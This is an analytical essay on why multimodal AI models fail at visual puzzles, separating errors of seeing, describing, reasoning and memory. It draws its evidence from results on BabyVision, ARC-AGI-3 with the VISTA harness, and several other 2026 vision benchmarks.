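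- *Seeing:* the tokens for the odd tiger are practically the same as the others, so the model guesses.
- *Describing:* the tokens differ, but the model writes "orange tiger, facing left" 49 times and finds no difference in its own list.
- *Reasoning:* the model correctly lists which tigers have ears, but loses its place in the list and answers "row 4, column 6".

Failures in seeing, describing and reasoning can all lead to the same wrong answer. The chain of thought may not show which one occurred either, because a model could write "all the tigers look identical" whether it failed to see the differences or failed to describe them.

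A better test replaces part of the work with something correct and checks whether the answer improves. An enlarged crop helps with seeing. A perfect caption takes over both seeing and describing, and so does a grid of symbols, here with 1 for a tiger with ears and 0 for one without:

```
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 0
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
1 1 1 1 1 1 1
```

| What failed | Effect of an enlarged crop | Effect of a perfect caption or grid |
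|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Helps | Helps |
| Describing | Helps little | Helps |
| Reasoning | Helps little | Helps little |

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model solves 40% of such puzzles from the picture, 55% with crops and 95% with grids. Failures in reasoning then account for about 5 points of its errors, and failures in seeing for at least 15. The other 40 points could come from failures in describing, or from details the model still can't see in the crops.

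Each substitute can also reveal too much. Whoever wrote the grid above had already noticed that the ears matter, which is most of the puzzle. A crop of one row leaves seven tigers to compare instead of 49, so it makes the search easier as well as the picture sharper. A prior may also override a detail that a model has seen, as with the three-legged peacock. Jin and colleagues' visual and textual probes are limited in a related way, because they separate reasoning from the use of the image but don't separate seeing from describing.

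### The case that words are the bottleneck

The tiger puzzle comes from BabyVision, a benchmark of 388 questions that people can answer largely by looking. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, started from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, and left out pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge. They tested 11 leading models of the time and 16 adults. Accuracy, in per cent, was as follows for the adults and the two best models:

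| Type of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting small differences | 92.3 | 46.2 | 27.3 |
| Following lines and paths | 94.6 | 43.4 | 34.9 |
| Judging shapes in space | 94.7 | 53.7 | 35.2 |
| Recognising patterns | 97.8 | 53.9 | 54.9 |
| All questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 |

On a selection of 20 questions, Gemini scored about 20 points below six-year-olds, and most of the other models scored below the average three-year-old.

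Chen and colleagues blame a "verbalization bottleneck". They argue that a model translates a picture into language before it reasons, and loses whatever words can't express. They support this with examples of Gemini's errors. In one, Gemini has to pick the piece that fits a gap. It describes one piece as having a "shoulder" and another a narrow "neck", then chooses the wrong piece. In another, three tangled lines lead from pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. Gemini describes each line's route in words, but changes lines at a crossing and swaps two of the bins.

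These examples fit the explanation, but they would look much the same if the model had seen the picture badly. A model that can't tell which line continues past a crossing will also describe the wrong route. Chen and colleagues did not supply correct descriptions or sharper crops, which could have distinguished the two explanations. The premise is also too strong, since the model can still attend to the image while it writes.

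Chen and colleagues offer evidence from one experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking by reinforcement learning on 1,400 similar puzzles. Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Each of the other three types improved by about six points or more, but accuracy on following lines fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They argue that this training mainly improves reasoning in words, and that a winding line is the hardest thing to put into words. The fall is about the size of the variation between runs, and results within this type were mixed, with metro maps improving by 8.3 points and mazes losing 5.0. The lack of improvement is still informative, but training that rewards only the final answer might also do little to improve seeing.

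Models still failed most of the questions when they could draw their answers instead of putting them into words, so words may not be the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of the questions so that an image generator could mark the solution on the picture. The best of the three generators, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%. All three scored zero on mazes and on tracing lines, although Gemini had solved 30% of the mazes in words. The two versions use different scoring, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, and a generator might see the right path but draw it badly.

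### What happened when models got better views

Scores on BabyVision have risen a lot since then. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists these results for its own models, in per cent:

| Model | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | – |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7 | 85.6 |

Kimi K3 scored 85.7% with Python, according to NVIDIA's page for the model. That is about eight points below the adults.

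The scores without code are evidence against the strong version of the bottleneck argument. Chen and colleagues suggested that progress might require new architectures that preserve visual information throughout the reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B builds on the architecture of Qwen3.5 and still writes its reasoning as text, yet it beat the best result in the original study by 16 points. More training on similar puzzles could explain much of the gain, by improving the model's vision, its descriptions or its choice of method.

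It is harder to tell whether the 19.9 points that code added to Qwen3.8-27B's score came from help with seeing, describing or reasoning. A program can enlarge part of the picture, which makes details easier to see. It can also trace a line pixel by pixel and return only the endpoint, so the model doesn't have to see the route, describe it or reason about it.

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a narrower test on 39 of the questions (20 mazes and 19 tangled-line puzzles). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41.0% correctly when it received each picture once. With tools to enlarge any region and read exact pixel colours, it averaged 63.2% over three runs. People scored 92.3%. The better view therefore closed over 40% of the model's gap with people, even though the model still reasoned in words, which is the supposed bottleneck.

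This suggests, though not conclusively, that the failures lie in seeing. Enlarging one crossing at a time also divides a long route into short pieces, and "goes straight on, then turns left" is easier to write correctly than a description of the whole line. The prompt also told the model to gather evidence and check each view. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to give the model the same instructions and divide the maze into sections without enlarging them.

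### A visual benchmark without pictures

*VISTA*'s most striking result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with coloured squares. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. In one game, black pieces move together with their reflections across a mirror line, and the player has to cover every yellow target. Each game has several levels, and the later ones add elements such as a second mirror line that the player can move.

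The benchmark rewards economy as well as success. If a first-time human player needs h actions for a level and the model needs a, the score for that level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

A model that takes 40 actions where a person takes 20 therefore scores 25%. Unfinished levels count as zero, later levels have more weight, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%. The human figure comes only from players who completed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

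Claude Opus 5 scored 40.68 on the 25 public games in the organisers' standard setup and 100.00 with VISTA, a harness that shows it pictures. A harness is the software around a model that determines what the model receives and which tools it can use. The model's weights were the same in both setups, but its reasoning effort was "high" in the standard setup and "xhigh" with VISTA. Han and colleagues calculated the 40.68 from the published scores for the public games alone, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a verified score of 30.16.

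The improvement with VISTA doesn't mean that Opus 5 had been bad at seeing, because the standard setup doesn't show the model any pictures. It sends each frame as text, in 64 rows of 64 numbers, with one number for each colour. This is like giving the model the perfect grid in the tiger puzzle, so its low score can't have come from an image encoder.

The standard setup also limits the model's memory. When the record of the game gets too long, the harness deletes the oldest turns. According to OpenAI, it also discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still has access to its recent moves and some short notes on them, but not the plans or discoveries behind them, so it has to work out the game again each turn.

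Text grids fill the context window faster than pictures do. One grid takes about 4,000 tokens, while the picture that Han and colleagues use for the same frame takes about 308, so a window of 175,000 tokens has room for about 44 grids or 568 pictures. An action can produce up to seven frames, for example when a piece slides across the board. In the worst case, the window would cover only the last six actions in text, compared with the last 81 in pictures.

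### Separating images from memory

Han and colleagues built up their harness one step at a time with GPT-5.6 Sol, starting from the standard setup with pictures instead of text. The table combines their scores with three results for text grids, two reported by OpenAI and one by Han and colleagues:

| Setup | Pictures | Text grids |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.32 | 13.33 |
| With more time and actions | 51.66 | – |
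| With a continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.82 | 38.3 |
| With notes that the model keeps for itself | 70.05 | – |
| With all past frames stored, and a tool to retrieve and enlarge them | 94.10 | – |
| With exact pixel colours on request (full VISTA) | 99.00 | About the same |

Replacing text with pictures seems to add 34 points in the standard setup. Han and colleagues take this as a sign of how much visual observations matter, but they also suggest that part of the gain comes from pictures taking up less space than text. The two results also come from different ways of running the model, so the 34-point difference isn't exact.

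OpenAI improved the model's memory but still gave it the frames as text rather than images. It kept the model's reasoning between actions and summarized old turns instead of deleting them. These memory changes alone raised the score from 13.3 to 38.3, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

The advantage of pictures also shrinks as the memory improves. It is 34 points in the standard setup, about 28 with a continuous conversation and close to zero in the full harness. The 28-point figure compares results from two laboratories, and Han and colleagues also allowed more time and actions. Scores in the full harness are near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference. Still, a model that needed pictures to understand these games should have done clearly worse there with text. With text, the model needed only slightly more actions than with pictures, though it used 71.9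 million tokens per game instead of 30.7 million.

Two other systems did equally well without pictures. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to its own agent software, which has a persistent memory and a supervisor that intervenes when the agent gets stuck. The system scored 100.00 from text grids alone. It took 6,624 actions, compared with 7,302 for Opus 5 in VISTA, although NVIDIA points out that this isn't a controlled comparison. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model writes its own scripts to search a text log of the whole game.

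In these games, models in the standard setup therefore failed mainly because of memory, which the division into seeing, describing and reasoning leaves out. A model can see a frame, describe it correctly and reason well about it, and still fail because it no longer has the earlier frame that explains the current one. The near-perfect scores also show that these models could reason well enough to solve the games once they had the information they needed. The scores are weak evidence about whether models lose information when they put images into words, because coloured squares on a grid are easy to describe.

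One step in the table does involve seeing. Storing past frames and letting the model inspect them added 24 points, the largest gain after the change from text to pictures. The model used this tool both to remember and to see. After one board reset, it retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns and pieced together a map. In another game, it enlarged three small blocks about 13 times to see which side of each had a purple marker. The pictures are enlarged copies of the 64-by-64 grid, so zooming in gives the encoder more tokens for the same few squares but no new information. The problem must therefore have been in how the model read the picture. The experiment doesn't separate the two uses, which would require a version that can retrieve old frames but not enlarge them.

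Changing the pictures themselves gives cleaner evidence about seeing. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well with pictures of 256 by 256 pixels as with the usual 512 by 512, but it did worse at 128 by 128, or about 20 tokens per frame. Increasing the size to 1,024 by 1,024 didn't help. Han and colleagues also redrew the games in three dimensions. The model's score fell from 99.00 to 84.12, and it needed 20,640 actions instead of 9,126. Since the rules stayed the same, most of this loss probably came from difficulty reading the scene.

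The perfect score is also weaker evidence of general ability because both models came out after the public games, and Han and colleagues can't rule out that the games were in the models' training data. This matters less for comparing the setups, since any advantage would apply to all of them.

### The strongest models in late 2026

Newer benchmarks give current models tools or real photographs, and the results are mixed. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, such as plots and photographs of laboratory gels. Models can run code and inspect the images, and a question counts as solved only if a model gets it right in all three attempts. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions solved (64%), and GPT-6 Astra solved 101.

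For one question, the model has to read the molecular weight of a faint protein spot labelled "22" off a scale at the side of a gel. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture four times, looked at it and gave the correct range of 40–50 kDa. Claude Sonnet 5.5 measured the positions of the spot and the scale and calculated 48.7 kDa. Grok 4.7 looked at 20 views of the image, drew reference lines and answered 50–70 kDa. It had apparently used the printed label and its arrow, which are slightly above the spot.

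Grok failed at seeing, in the broad sense that it picked out the wrong object. Its measurements seem to have been sound, and more of them wouldn't have helped. The overall results also suggest that looking more often isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro solved about three quarters of the questions at least once but only 45% on every attempt, so its result changed between attempts on roughly 30% of them. The original image is the same each time, and very probably so are its image tokens. A detail missing from those tokens can't by itself explain why the model succeeds on one attempt and fails on the next. The difference must come from where the model then crops the image, how it describes what it finds, and what it concludes, though lucky guesses will account for some of the changes. The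 questions that the model never solves are more likely to involve a failure of seeing, but they could equally require knowledge or reasoning that it lacks.

Artificial Analysis also considers models without native vision, which have to interpret the images through tools. Such a model has no encoder that could miss a detail. It could have a program read the colours along a line and return them as numbers, in effect making its own symbolic grid. This can work for measuring the height of a spot, but the model still has to decide which dark pixels are the spot, and Grok failed at that step even with native vision.

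Models still trail people by a wide margin on tasks that people do at a glance. Humanity's Sixth Sense uses images and videos to test what Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, calls "intuitive visual reasoning". People score 93.1%. Gemini 4 Argon now leads the models with 55.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 53.6%, a difference well within the margin of error of about four points. Scale made the benchmark with Elorian, which sells a visual model and so has a commercial interest in showing that general models see poorly, but that is no reason to dismiss a gap of almost 40 points. The score alone doesn't show whether the models miss details or misjudge what the details mean. Adding a test with correct captions would help distinguish the two.

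On Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, by contrast, the best model matches the human baseline. The benchmark gives an agent about 20 photographs of an apartment's interior and asks for a floor plan. The agent does this for 50 apartments in a row and can keep notes between apartments. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, Gemini 4 Carbon and the human baseline both score 0.586. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.497, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the previous generation, scores 0.265. The human baseline covers only 12 of the apartments, so the exact tie is partly luck.

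Half of the score depends on which rooms connect:

overlap = connections in both plans / connections in either plan

Suppose the real apartment has doors from the hall to the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, and another from the kitchen to the living room. If a model gets three of these right and adds a door that doesn't exist, the two plans share three out of five connections, an overlap of 0.6.

When the benchmark came out in May 2026, all the models got the number of rooms right about 90% of the time, but the weaker ones did worse on how the rooms connected. They could evidently recognise a kitchen or a bedroom, but had difficulty combining the photographs, for instance working out that a door in one picture is the same door seen from the other side in another. This points to failures of reasoning, though matching two views of a door also depends partly on seeing.

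Describing the floor plan in words is unlikely to be the obstacle here, because a short list such as "hall–kitchen, hall–bedroom" contains everything this part of the score measures. A model can therefore match people at floor plans and still have trouble with a tangled line or a torn edge, which are harder to describe. A score that also depended on the exact shape of each room would be a harder test of what gets lost in words.
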